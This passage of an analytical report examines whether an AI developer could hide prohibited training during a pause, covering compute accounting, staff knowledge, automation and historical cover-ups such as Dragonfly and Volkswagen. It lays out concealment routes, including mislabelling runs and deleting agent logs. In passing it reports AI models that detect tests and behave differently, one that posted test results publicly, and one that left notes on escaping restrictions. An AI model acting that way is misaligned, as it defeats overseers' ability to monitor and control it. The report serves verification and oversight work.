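The threshold for a single job has to be far below the legal limit, or the provider would miss a run split into pieces. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24. To stay below that, a developer would have to split the largest run into more than 500 pieces, each equivalent to about 320 H100s running for 90 days. Disguising the pieces with fake activity would not reduce the total, because the training would still need the same operations.

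Simultaneous jobs would also produce a great deal of network traffic. For example, if the model had 100 billion weights, each update took 2 bytes per weight, and the teams exchanged updates once a second, each copy would send roughly 1.6 million terabytes in 90 days. Researchers have found ways to train with about 1/500 of the communication, but each copy would still send about 3,100 terabytes, as much as 2,200 full checkpoints of the same model. They have tested these methods only on models of up to 1 billion weights, using four servers with eight GPUs each. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their proposal would fail if teams could train parts of a large model almost independently and join them at the end.

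A run split over time needs much less communication, since each team only has to pass a checkpoint to the next. An engineer watching the network could easily miss these transfers and would have to rely on the job records.

Seferis and Fist reason from assumptions about what cloud providers can measure, and they have not tried the method on real records. They designed it for a provider with many customers, most of whom never train a leading model. One million H100s at the speed assumed here perform 10^26 operations in about three days, so an AI company's total would exceed the limit and raise an alarm in any normal week. Adding up the teams' budgets is useful only if someone also knows how much chip time the permitted work should have taken.

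### Reconciling the chip time

Reconciliation compares the chip time a company had with the chip time that its users, products and approved projects account for, much as an accountant checks a bank balance against receipts. Baker and colleagues include it among the goals of verifying an international agreement. Inspectors would check that the declared uses of known data centres add up to the total they expect, which they might estimate from power meters.

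One million H100s provide 2,160 million chip-hours in 90 days. Invented accounts for such a company might look like this:

| Use | Million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 900 |
| Inference for the company's own staff | 300 |
| Approved research | 450 |
| Repairs, restarts and idle time | 160 |
| Unexplained | 350 |
| Total available | 2,160 |

The unexplained computing hours would be enough for the largest run, but they would not prove that one took place, because even honestly kept accounts never balance exactly.

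The smaller the hidden run, the more accurate the accounts must be. If the accounts can be wrong by up to 5 percent of the total in either direction, an honest company could have as much as 5 percent of its chip time unexplained. A company hiding the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would have between 11 and 21 percent unexplained, so an auditor could tell the two apart. With a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the unexplained share could be anywhere from below zero to 8 percent, and the auditor often could not tell. An auditor can be sure of exposing a run only if the possible error is less than half of the run's share of the fleet. The error must therefore be below about 8 percent for the 5 × 10^26 run, 1.6 percent for the 10^26 run and 0.16 percent for the 10^25 run.

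A company with complete scheduler records could probably account for its chip-hours to within 8 percent if it measured idle time instead of assuming a typical figure. An auditor who assumed that 17 percent of the chips were idle, as in Meta's larger research cluster, could miss the largest run. Accuracy of 1.6 percent would require careful records of failed jobs, repairs and repeated work. At 0.16 percent, the auditor could leave no more than about 3.5 million of the 2,160 million chip-hours unaccounted for, which seems unrealistic for a fleet that changes every week.

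A company's total computing can be hard to establish. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. That is about half of its spending on computing that quarter. Short-term computing costs more, so the money would have bought less than half of the chip time, but an auditor who counted only long-term contracts would still miss a very large number of chips. Cloud companies also use chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding those chips could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent, so the accounts have to treat them consistently.

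Outsiders' estimates are far too rough to reveal a hidden run. Epoch AI estimated the size of OpenAI's fleet from the electrical power the company disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The 90 percent range spans more than 930,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times what the largest run would need. A second method, based on OpenAI's spending, gave almost the same answer for the end of 2025 but a figure about a third higher for the end of 2024. Only the company and its suppliers have records precise enough to reconcile.

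Even if the totals were perfectly accurate, the comparison could miss a run that was falsely labelled. If the company entered the largest run as inference for its own staff, the accounts would show about 650 million hours of internal inference and almost nothing unexplained. The auditor would need independent evidence that the staff had used that much. Past use may be a poor guide, because the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

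Published accounts do not separate these uses. The outlet's estimate for Anthropic combines training, research and internal use into one sum of at least $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026. A secret run costing $680 million would be about 11 percent of that sum, and an investor who read the filing could not find it. The staff who divide the company's chips among its teams would have a much better chance of finding it. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so somebody there presumably sees most of the budget. If that person had compared each team's chip time with what its work should need, their statement would cover far more of the company than one from a member of a single team.

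The accounts would also have to become more accurate over time. Estimates that Seferis and Fist cite suggest that the operations needed for a given ability fall to a third in a year. If that happened while the company's fleet quadrupled, a run producing a model as capable as the 5 × 10^26 one would shrink from 16 percent of the fleet to about 1.3 percent. The accounts would then be certain to expose it only if they were accurate to within about 0.7 percent, instead of 8.

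### Experiments too small to show

Reconciliation cannot expose prohibited research that needs only a few chips. About half of the innovations studied in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed that few. Scher, summarising the study by Barnett (2025), puts the upper limit for such research at 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total.

An experiment of 10^21 FLOP would take about 700 H100-hours at the speed assumed here, or less than four days on eight H100s. The largest run would use as much chip time as 500,000 such experiments. Even accounts accurate to 0.16 percent, which is enough to expose the 10^25 run, could miss about 5,000 of these experiments in 90 days.

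Barnett's result concerns the number of innovations, not their importance, so it does not show that small experiments produced half of the progress. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Scher says it is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing holds back research at the leading companies, so it is hard to say how much progress a developer could make with small experiments alone.

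Larger tests of promising methods would be easier to find, but not necessarily from the company's total computing use. A test of 10^25 FLOP would be 10,000 times as large as one of Barnett's small experiments, but spread over 90 days, it would occupy only about 0.3 percent of a fleet of one million chips.

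## How many people would have to know, during the run and after it?

A run too small to stand out in the company's accounts still needs people to plan it, start it and keep it going, and any of them could tell someone else. Some would know what the job is and that the pause forbids it. Others would contribute without knowing, such as a data engineer who prepares text for "the next model" or a technician who replaces a faulty chip. Many more would have no part in the work but might notice something odd, such as a longer queue for chips.

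Someone who knows the run's purpose cannot truthfully say that training has stopped, so the company depends on that person to lie or keep quiet. The data engineer and the colleague who noticed the queue don't know the purpose, so both can sign an attestation in good faith. The colleague may not mention the queue unless asked.

The wording of a pause affects how many people have to know that a run breaks it. OpenAI's August pause covered RL only for models meant for release. A hundred researchers could have trained such a model believing it was an experiment, while only the few executives who planned to release it knew otherwise. If a pause banned all pretraining, everyone on the run who could recognise pretraining would know. If it capped perplexity, only the people who tested the model would know for certain.

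### What a training run needs people for

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits contributors by what they did, so one can count the people behind each part of a large run. The last column of the table is an inference about a hidden run of the same kind.

| Function | People credited for GPT-4 | What they could do without knowing the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 36 | Collect and clean text that any later model might use |
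| Training code | 14 for the software that spreads training over many machines, 15 for the model's design and optimization | Improve shared tools, but probably not design the model |
| Cluster reliability | 10 for expanding the cluster, 8 for checking the hardware | Install, test and repair machines |
| Monitoring of the run | 24 | Very little, because they watch the model learn |
| Evaluation | 21 for tests of ability | Test a model without hearing where it came from |
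| Approval of spending | 2 for allocating chips, 6 for contracts, pricing and finance | Approve a sum for a project with a vague name |

These numbers overlap, so adding them up would give far too many people. The pretraining part of the list contains only 68 different names. The 24 people who monitored the run, a task OpenAI calls "training run babysitting", include all 14 who worked on the software for spreading training over machines, all eight who checked the hardware, and seven of the 15 who worked on design and optimization. Together, these four jobs involved 32 people. The other 36 worked on data or on expanding the cluster, and in a hidden run many of them could have done the same work without learning what it was for.

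A prohibited RL run might have a smaller core team. The same report lists 12 people for GPT-4's main RL and fine-tuning runs, although 39 contributed to the datasets.

A contributor list can overstate how many people a secret run needs. It may include someone who wrote a useful tool a year before training began, and a company that wanted secrecy would choose a smaller team. It also leaves people out. OpenAI thanks its staff in finance, law, operations and recruiting without naming them, and thanks Microsoft for designing and managing the infrastructure without naming the employees who did it. A list also omits people who only saw the job in a queue.

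The GPT-4 list is also more than three years old. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has similar categories, including leads for supercomputing and hardware health and six people for "Resource Allocation & Problem Solving", so these functions still existed for the next model. The card is little help in estimating how many people each function would need in 2026.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, needed far more people. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on an OpenAI podcast, quotes a speaker as saying that it took "hundreds of people" and almost all of the company's effort. The team began the project about two years before the launch and spent around a year on preparation, including trial runs, before the main run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained the model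 on exactly the same software and hardware as GPT-4.

A small, closed team would also find it harder to fix problems. During the GPT-4.5 run, engineers faced several faults that seemed unrelated. They voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct answer, a rare bug in the widely used open-source software PyTorch. Someone found it by reading code that most people never use. A team that could not ask colleagues for help might have taken much longer, and each colleague it did ask would have learned that a large run was having problems.

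The notes also report that experience and better systems have made it easier to retrain a model like GPT-4. A developer that repeated a familiar method on a familiar cluster would therefore need fewer people than one attempting its largest run yet. If staff watch the run around the clock, keeping two people on duty takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight people working 40 hours each. With that as the minimum, and GPT-4's 32 closest contributors plus a few executives as the maximum, roughly 10 to 40 people might have to know the purpose of a repeat run. For a run that needed new systems, as GPT-4.5 did, the number might be a hundred or more.

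### Could a few dozen people keep it secret?

The best-known argument that a small group would be enough concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster listed in the GPT-4 credits, predicted in 2025 that a company would by default keep its first AGI secret for some months. He expected that only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams in a closed part of the company would know what the system could do. He guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce an important new ability after it first appeared.

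Kokotajlo expects the secrecy to last longer than that. Companies will divide up their information more strictly, and AI will take over research that used to require people. Leaders will have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm the public, spur competitors or lead the government to shut the project down. He concludes that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the system could be trusted.

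Kokotajlo's figure of a few dozen is close to the estimate for a repeat run, but it counts the people who judge whether the system is safe, and more would know that it existed. His argument also assumes that closing off a project conceals it. As discussed in earlier sections, such restrictions protect methods well but do much less to hide the fact that chips are busy, and the engineers who maintain those chips would be outside the closed group. Kokotajlo acknowledges that some kinds of training may be too hard to conceal, such as continuous learning from millions of conversations with customers.

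Like OpenAI's work on o1, the project Scher describes would not break any rule. He expects a legal ban to make people much less willing to do the work it forbids. He guesses that total effort on forbidden AI research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

The secret would be harder to keep if some of the people asked to join refused, because they would still know about the run. If half refused, the company would have to ask 64 people to form a team of 32, and those who refused might have the strongest reasons to report it. The company could reduce this risk by sounding people out in vague terms or by choosing people it already trusted.

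If each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of revealing the run within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one person reveals it is about 28 percent for 32 people, 47 percent for 64 and 95 percent for 300. The 1 percent is invented, and people do not decide independently. A team of loyal volunteers might be much less likely to expose the run, while one resignation might encourage several others to speak.

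Kokotajlo thinks that company leaders would bring in the White House if they feared a whistleblower, so that the president would see anyone who spoke up as a traitor. That might help a company that was breaking a voluntary promise. But if the government had ordered the pause, the company would have to confess the violation to the people responsible for stopping it.

### What automation changes

AI systems already do much of the work that would otherwise require people who understand a run. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal research platform. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent figure, so it is an estimate by an interested party. Claude also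 writes more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer.

If the number of people on a run fell in proportion to the work that Claude led, the group of 32 closest to GPT-4's training would shrink to about 24. This estimate is crude because staff numbers need not fall in that proportion, and people who supervise agents still learn what the agents are doing.

Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but that once AI systems can do the research themselves, "only compute is needed". He is mainly concerned with data centres that governments do not know about. A known company would still need people to install, repair and pay for its chips.

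Agents would replace the researchers who design a model, write its training code and monitor the run long before they replaced technicians, cluster engineers and finance staff. Those researchers are the people most likely to know the run's purpose. A company might then have as many employees as before who could notice something odd but hardly any who could explain it, because the remaining staff usually see only that chips are busy or that money has been spent. If someone asked them what the chips were doing, they could truthfully say that agents were running on them, which would sound ordinary because running agents is inference.

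In the autumn of 2026, AI agents could not yet carry out a training run without human help. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed human intervention, and a month-long training run is much longer than those tasks. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, and somebody would have to decide to start the run. But the team could be small, since one trusted researcher could assist hundreds of agents.

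Agents also leave written records, because they normally work through instructions, code and messages that a computer can save. Researchers can avoid leaving such records by discussing a prohibited run in person. A company could restrict or delete the agents' logs, and ordinary staff would struggle to find the important ones. For example, 500 agents working on a hidden project would be less than 2 percent of the 30,000 on Anthropic's platform. Someone with permission to search all the logs could still find evidence of the run, even if no colleague had mentioned it.

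A developer could not be sure that its agents would keep a project secret, either, because agents that disobey might expose it by accident. One OpenAI model posted its test results on GitHub. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's restrictions.

The effect on outside inspectors is mixed. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer moral and legal objections. An inspector could reasonably ask to read everything an AI agent wrote during a pause, but few people would accept the same scrutiny of an employee's conversations.

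### What happens to the finished model

A prohibited run leaves the company with a set of weights in storage. They have little value until somebody uses them, and using them usually involves more people.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a guide to how companies use AI systems internally, describes possible access ranging from the whole company to a select few, such as its leadership or executive board. If the whole company used a prohibited model, thousands of people would see that it was better than the last one and might ask where it came from. Restricting it to the leadership would raise few questions, but a handful of executives would gain little from a model that could have been speeding up everyone's research.

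AI agents offer a way around this trade-off. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that AI systems may be among those with access to an internal model. A prohibited model could write code or design experiments for a small team, and other employees would see only the results. They might notice that the team had become unusually productive and attribute it to talented people or better tools.

The company could also lie about when it trained the model. Developers often hold a finished model for months before releasing it, so colleagues might believe that training ended before the pause began. Only people who know which checkpoints existed on the day the pause began could contradict this. A dated list of those checkpoints would help an outsider more than general assurances from many employees who had never seen such a list.

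Impressive results can reveal that a model exists even if nobody outside the company can use it. The model in the GitHub incident made headlines in May 2026 for its ability in mathematics, though OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI chose to publicise that work, and a company hiding a prohibited run would avoid doing so. But if it kept every striking result secret, it would lose some of the model's benefit. It could instead publish a result and credit human researchers, but they would then have to answer other experts' questions about how they found it.

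Turning the model into a product would involve many more people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits just under 70 people for deployment, about 60 of whom do not appear in its pretraining list. The deployment staff wrote software to run the model, kept the service reliable and watched for misuse. About 40 people from outside OpenAI also tested the model before its release. Most of these people would not need to know when or how a model was trained, but all of them could compare it with its predecessor.

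In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. Participants also named the money to be made from selling a model, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about new abilities as pressures towards openness. These opinions concern legal models. Boasting about a prohibited model would be dangerous, but the company would still want to earn money from it.

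The same study raises the possibility that a company could sell a weaker version and keep the full model for itself. Customers would see only a modest improvement. The staff preparing the weaker version might learn that it came from an unannounced larger model, or they might receive only a dataset of the larger model's answers and fine-tune a permitted model on it.

Waiting until the pause ended to release the model would avoid most of these problems, but the timing could reveal the run. The largest run considered earlier takes 90 days, and OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4. If a company launched a much larger pretrained model three weeks after a year-long pause, even employees who knew nothing about the run could see that the model must have been trained earlier. The company would then have to show that the training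 had finished before the pause began.

### Unexplained gains in ability

Scher proposes a check that does not depend on finding anyone who knows about the run. Under an international agreement that limited both computing and research to stop AI systems from improving, outside evaluators would test companies' models over time. If the models improved anyway, that would suggest somebody had used more computing, better methods or both.

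The evaluators need access to the model, so the check cannot find a model that a company keeps entirely secret. Researchers also cannot accurately predict how much ability a given amount of training should produce, and some models can now detect tests and may behave differently during them. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain in ability only as a reason to investigate further.

Under a narrower pause, permitted work could easily cause the same gain. A model can score higher because engineers wrote better instructions for it, gave it a search engine or a calculator, or let it reason longer before answering. Permitted fine-tuning can also teach it a skill that the tests happen to measure.

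Someone who saw only a model's improvement might suspect a large hidden pretraining run that never happened, because training after pretraining can also improve a model greatly. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, which researchers developed around September 2024, made it possible to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training would produce an equally good model.

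If the pause prohibited that further training, however, its small scale would make it easier to hide. At the price of $1.95 an hour used earlier, $2 million buys about one million H100-hours, or roughly 475 chips for 90 days. RL runs are probably much larger now, but the example shows that a prohibited run can be small and still greatly improve a model.

A jump in test scores is stronger evidence of a hidden run if permitted work rarely causes one. Take the 20 percent estimate from the earlier examples, and suppose that a hidden run would cause a visible jump 80 percent of the time. If permitted work would cause one 40 percent of the time, seeing a jump raises the estimate to about 33 percent. If permitted work would cause one only 10 percent of the time, the estimate rises to about 67 percent. All these figures are invented.

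An evaluator could rule out some of the innocent explanations by running the weights that the company saved before the pause with the current instructions, tools and reasoning time. If the old weights reach the new score, further training isn't needed to explain the improvement. If they fall well short, the company has probably changed the weights, and the evaluator can ask which permitted fine-tuning accounts for the difference.

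Perplexity could narrow the explanation further. It misses most progress made after pretraining, which is a weakness in a speed limit but useful here. If the new model solves many more problems but predicts ordinary text no better than the old one, the gain probably came from RL, fine-tuning or tools. If it also predicts text much better, more pretraining is a likelier cause. This test only works on text that is new to the model. According to Deciphr AI, the GPT-4.5 team took great care to keep such text out of its training data. An employee with access to the old and new weights could compare both problem-solving and perplexity without seeing the cluster or knowing anyone who worked on the run.

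## What happened when other organisations hid work from their own people?

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI company kept training in secret after promising to stop. The closest evidence comes from organisations that hid other kinds of work from their staff. The important facts in each case are what the organisation hid, what it told most of its staff, who noticed inconsistencies, and how the secret came out.

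### Google's Dragonfly

Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search engine that would obey China's censorship rules. It is the closest parallel to a disputed training pause, because managers told staff that the work was winding down and some employees checked whether it was.

The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes how Google hid a project from most of its staff, drawing on accounts from four people who had worked on it. A few executives began discussing the plan in 2016, and engineers started on a prototype in early 2017. Google told only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees about the project. Managers kept its teams apart, even on technical questions, and made them communicate through the staff of Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China. Leaders often discussed the project only in person and took no notes at high-level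 meetings. They warned some of the staff involved that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with other colleagues.

Google didn't tell most of its employees about Dragonfly. They learned of it in August 2018, when The Intercept reported on it, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated” …*. By then, several hundred people had kept the secret for more than 18 months. That is far more people than the 10 to 40 who might have to know the purpose of a repeat training run.

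The project may also have been hidden from some of Google's leaders. Co-founder Sergey Brin told staff that he had known nothing about Dragonfly before the press report. Members of the project were not allowed to raise it directly with him, chief executive Sundar Pichai or other top leaders, and two of them suspected that Beaumont had exaggerated Brin's support. Pichai did know about the project. But if Brin's account is true, he could have honestly denied that it existed. An executive's attestation about a training pause could likewise be sincere but false if the people running the project had kept that executive uninformed.

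Google's Dragonfly engineers studied what people in China search for, using queries typed into 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. Company rules required Google's privacy team to review such work, and the team had the authority to object, but it didn't know about the work for months, until The Intercept reported it. Members of the team then confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) cites two sources who said that this effectively ended the project.

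The first report also led to more leaks, and within days several more Google employees had confirmed the plan to other news organisations. The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018) cites a source who said managers responded by cutting off access to every document about the project, then restoring it one document at a time.

### Had Dragonfly really stopped?

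On 11 December 2018, Pichai told a committee of the US Congress that "right now" Google had no plans to launch a search service in China. He added that over 100 people had worked on the project at one point, as Reuters reported in *Google has 'no plans' to launch Chinese search engine*. People who had worked on it told The Intercept (2018) that the number was closer to 300. Both figures can be true, but a listener would have imagined a much smaller project from Pichai's answer.

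A few days later, Caesar Sengupta, one of the executives leading Dragonfly, wrote to its staff. He repeated that there were no plans to launch and said managers had started moving people to different "cost centers", the headings under which Google budgets for its staff, to match what they were really working on. According to sources who knew the project, the engineers were to finish what they were doing and then join other teams, and nobody ordered them to stop at once.

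Neither statement promised to stop development, and a company can keep building a product it has no plans to launch. In July, before the project became public, Google's head of search had told the engineers to get it ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed". Code prepared this way stays useful after its authors have moved on, much as a checkpoint does after a training run stops.

Some employees who had never worked on Dragonfly wanted better evidence, so they watched the code for Maotai and Longfei, two phone apps that Google had planned to release in China, and shared what they found on an internal mailing list. The Intercept (2019) reported their results in March, citing three people at Google. The employees had counted about 500 changes to the code in December and more than 400 between January and February, which they took as a sign that parts of the project were still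 in development. About 100 people were still under Dragonfly's cost centre.

The numbers are ambiguous. One source said that the code had received about 150 to 500 changes a month since August 2017, so December was as busy as any month on record, even though managers had already begun to move engineers elsewhere. But if the 400 changes were the total for January and February together, as the wording suggests, the average was just over 200 a month. That is less than half of December's figure and near the bottom of the usual range, roughly as one would expect from a project that was closing down. The count also includes changes that removed old features as well as those that added new ones.

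People who knew the project suggested an innocent explanation, that engineers were still wrapping up their work. This fits the instruction they had received and could explain the busy December, if people hurried to finish their tasks before changing teams. The budget figure is weak evidence too. Sengupta implied in his message that the cost centres were out of date, and he mentioned that some staff had already moved to related work, such as improving Google's handling of Chinese for users everywhere.

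Critics of Dragonfly disagreed about whether it had ended. One source who knew the project well believed it had, but wanted Google to renounce censorship publicly. Colin McMillen, an engineer who had left Google that February, said he and his colleagues had seen "strong indications that something is still happening". He expected the company to try again in a year or two under another name.

Google did not answer The Intercept's request for comment, but it told The Verge that the speculation was "wholly inaccurate" and "there's no work happening on Dragonfly". The reply, quoted in Futurism's *Censorship Lives*, added that the team had moved to new projects. In July 2019, Google's head of public policy, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate committee that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly, as Fortune reported in *Google has terminated Project Dragonfly, its censored Chinese search engine* (2019).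 A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that this was nothing new. Asked whether Google might launch a censored search engine, the spokesperson repeated that it had no plans to.

A calculation with invented percentages suggests how far the employees' findings should have moved someone who was unsure. Suppose an observer thought it 20 percent likely that Google was secretly continuing the project. Suppose also that a continuing project would leave traces like these 90 percent of the time, and that an honest closure would leave them 60 percent of the time because of the unfinished work. The traces would then raise the estimate only to about 27 percent. If the code had still been changing at that rate six months later, an honest closure would have been a much poorer explanation. If an honest closure would produce such late activity only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would rise from 20 to about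 69 percent. A second count, months after the first, can therefore be stronger evidence than the first.

The same applies to the code and budget records of an AI company. In the first weeks of a training pause, leftover code changes and out-of-date budget headings would be normal even if the company was keeping its word. An employee who noted the level of activity on the first day and looked again after three months would have much better evidence than one who looked only once. Reading the code changes would help even more, because an engineer can often tell whether a colleague is shutting a system down or improving it.

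Google's employees could make their count only because they could still see the code. The company had cut off most staff's access to Dragonfly's documents in August 2018, and could presumably have done the same with its code. A developer hiding a prohibited run would have Google's example to learn from.

### Volkswagen's "acoustic function"

Volkswagen hid software that let its diesel cars cheat on American emissions tests. The fullest account is the statement of facts in the company's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, which Volkswagen accepted as true. Regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and published the pattern of speeds they used. The software recognised the pattern and kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the limit. On the road it switched to another mode, in which emissions were sometimes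 35 times the limit. Volkswagen put such software in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

The software had a harmless-sounding name, the "acoustic function". A Volkswagen engineer used that name in May 2006 when he wrote to colleagues about a program that originally came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. He warned that it was pure "cycle-beating", meaning that it existed to defeat the test, and that they could not use it in that form for the American cars. That November, an employee of IAV, an engineering firm half-owned by Volkswagen, wrote the documentation for a change that turned the "acoustic function" into the cheating software. IAV's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice lists other names that the people involved used, including "switch logic", "emissions-tight mode" and the more explicit "cycle beating".

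Anyone who saw "acoustic function" in a list of software changes would probably have assumed that it concerned engine noise. Neither plea agreement includes a claim that somebody chose the name to mislead colleagues, and it clearly didn't mislead the engineers who worked on the software. The man who wrote the 2006 email knew what the function did. A false label on a training job would likewise mislead only people who did not open the job.

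Volkswagen told customers, dealers and regulators that the cars met the standards, and advertised them as "clean diesel". Most of its staff presumably heard the same message, but several people in the engine department objected. In the autumn of 2006, junior engineers took their doubts to the head of the department, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

The deception later caused a fault in customers' cars. Parts began to fail in 2012, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much strain on their exhaust systems. The engineers used a document to explain this to two senior managers, who both told them to destroy it. The engineers then made the software better at detecting a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a dynamometer test. Some of them again had misgivings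 and asked one of the same two managers to decide. He approved the change in April 2013.

All of these objections went to managers who already approved of the software or came to approve of it. According to the statement of facts, no Volkswagen employee told American regulators about the two modes until August 2015, more than nine years after the engineer's email. Four successive heads of the engine department knew about the cheating during that time.

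The secret came out because people outside the company measured the cars' emissions. West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. Two were Volkswagens with the cheating software, and they emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and asked the company increasingly specific questions. For over a year, Volkswagen answered with false explanations and offered repairs that did not address the cause.

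Regulators eventually threatened to withhold approval for the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script that would keep the software hidden at the next meeting. The following day, one employee ignored the script and explained that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

The measurements revealed a discrepancy, which led officials to ask questions that employees could answer only by telling the truth or by lying to an official. Eventually one employee told the truth. A witness at an AI company might also tell the truth if asked a precise question, such as why one building used so much power in a month when training had supposedly stopped. A general question about whether the company is keeping its promise is much easier to evade.

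Volkswagen also shows that a simple estimate of the chance of a leak can be unreliable. As the company prepared to confess, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, many of which investigators at the company later recovered. Suppose 40 people knew about the software throughout, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, the figure used earlier for a training run. There would then be about a 97 percent chance that at least one of them exposed it within nine years. Yet nobody did until university researchers had found the discrepancy and regulators had followed it up. The number who knew is uncertain, but either each person was much less likely to speak than the estimate assumes, or their decisions were far from independent. Either could happen because colleagues who have all taken part in something illegal share an interest in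 keeping quiet.

### Two secret state programmes

Governments have hidden much larger efforts from the people who worked on them. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them knew only that their work would help win the war and that they must not talk about it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made compartmentalization its central security rule. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and adjusted knobs on machines that separated uranium, and nobody told them what the machines were for.

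Some people did notice oddities. Workers at Oak Ridge saw that a great deal of material arrived and almost nothing seemed to leave. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee that looked for waste in military spending, began to ask about an enormous plant in Washington State, but the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed why. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, such as Klaus Fuchs, supplied the details. Most of the workers did not learn what they had been making until 6 August 1945, when Truman, by then president, announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

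Few of those workers could have recognised what they saw, because hardly anyone in 1943 knew what a uranium plant looked like, whereas many engineers at an AI company would recognise a training run. A data centre's electricians, technicians and building staff are more like the 1943 workers, because they can do their jobs for years without learning what the computers are calculating. The project had also broken no promise, so a worker who guessed its purpose had no violation to report.

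The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. Soviet leaders then broke the treaty by secretly expanding their weapons programme, and from 1974 they ran much of it through Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian organisation developing medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did some of that work as well, which made the cover easier to believe.

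Biopreparat's employees heard different explanations of their work, depending on their security clearance. Many believed their research was purely civilian. Others learned that it had a military side but thought this was defence against foreign weapons. A smaller group knew the aim was to build weapons. Ken Alibek, who rose to be the organisation's deputy head, later said he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. Someone could therefore know the whole truth about the work and still feel it was justified. Managers at an AI company might similarly persuade a team that competitors were ignoring the pause.

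The defensive explanation was hard for laboratory staff to disprove, because vaccine research on a dangerous germ uses many of the same methods as weapons research. RL similarly shares many methods with evaluation. Producing a germ by the ton is much harder to explain as medical research, just as a month of pretraining on thousands of chips is hard to explain as a test.

In 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues later mapped where the victims had been and found that most lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The laboratory belonged to the army, not to Biopreparat, but the accident gave outsiders a strong clue to the wider programme.

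The decisive evidence on Biopreparat came from senior insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, and that year the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the weapons programme had continued after the treaty. By then Biopreparat had existed for about eighteen years.

### A technician at AT&T

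Mark Klein, a technician at the American telephone company AT&T, saw signs of a secret programme because he looked after the cables it used. He had worked for the company for more than 20 years, according to Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006). His job included maintaining the fibre-optic lines that carried internet traffic through a building in San Francisco. He noticed that the light signal in those lines had been split, so that an exact copy of the data went elsewhere. He concluded that the copy went through a secret room in the building to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American government's electronic spying service.

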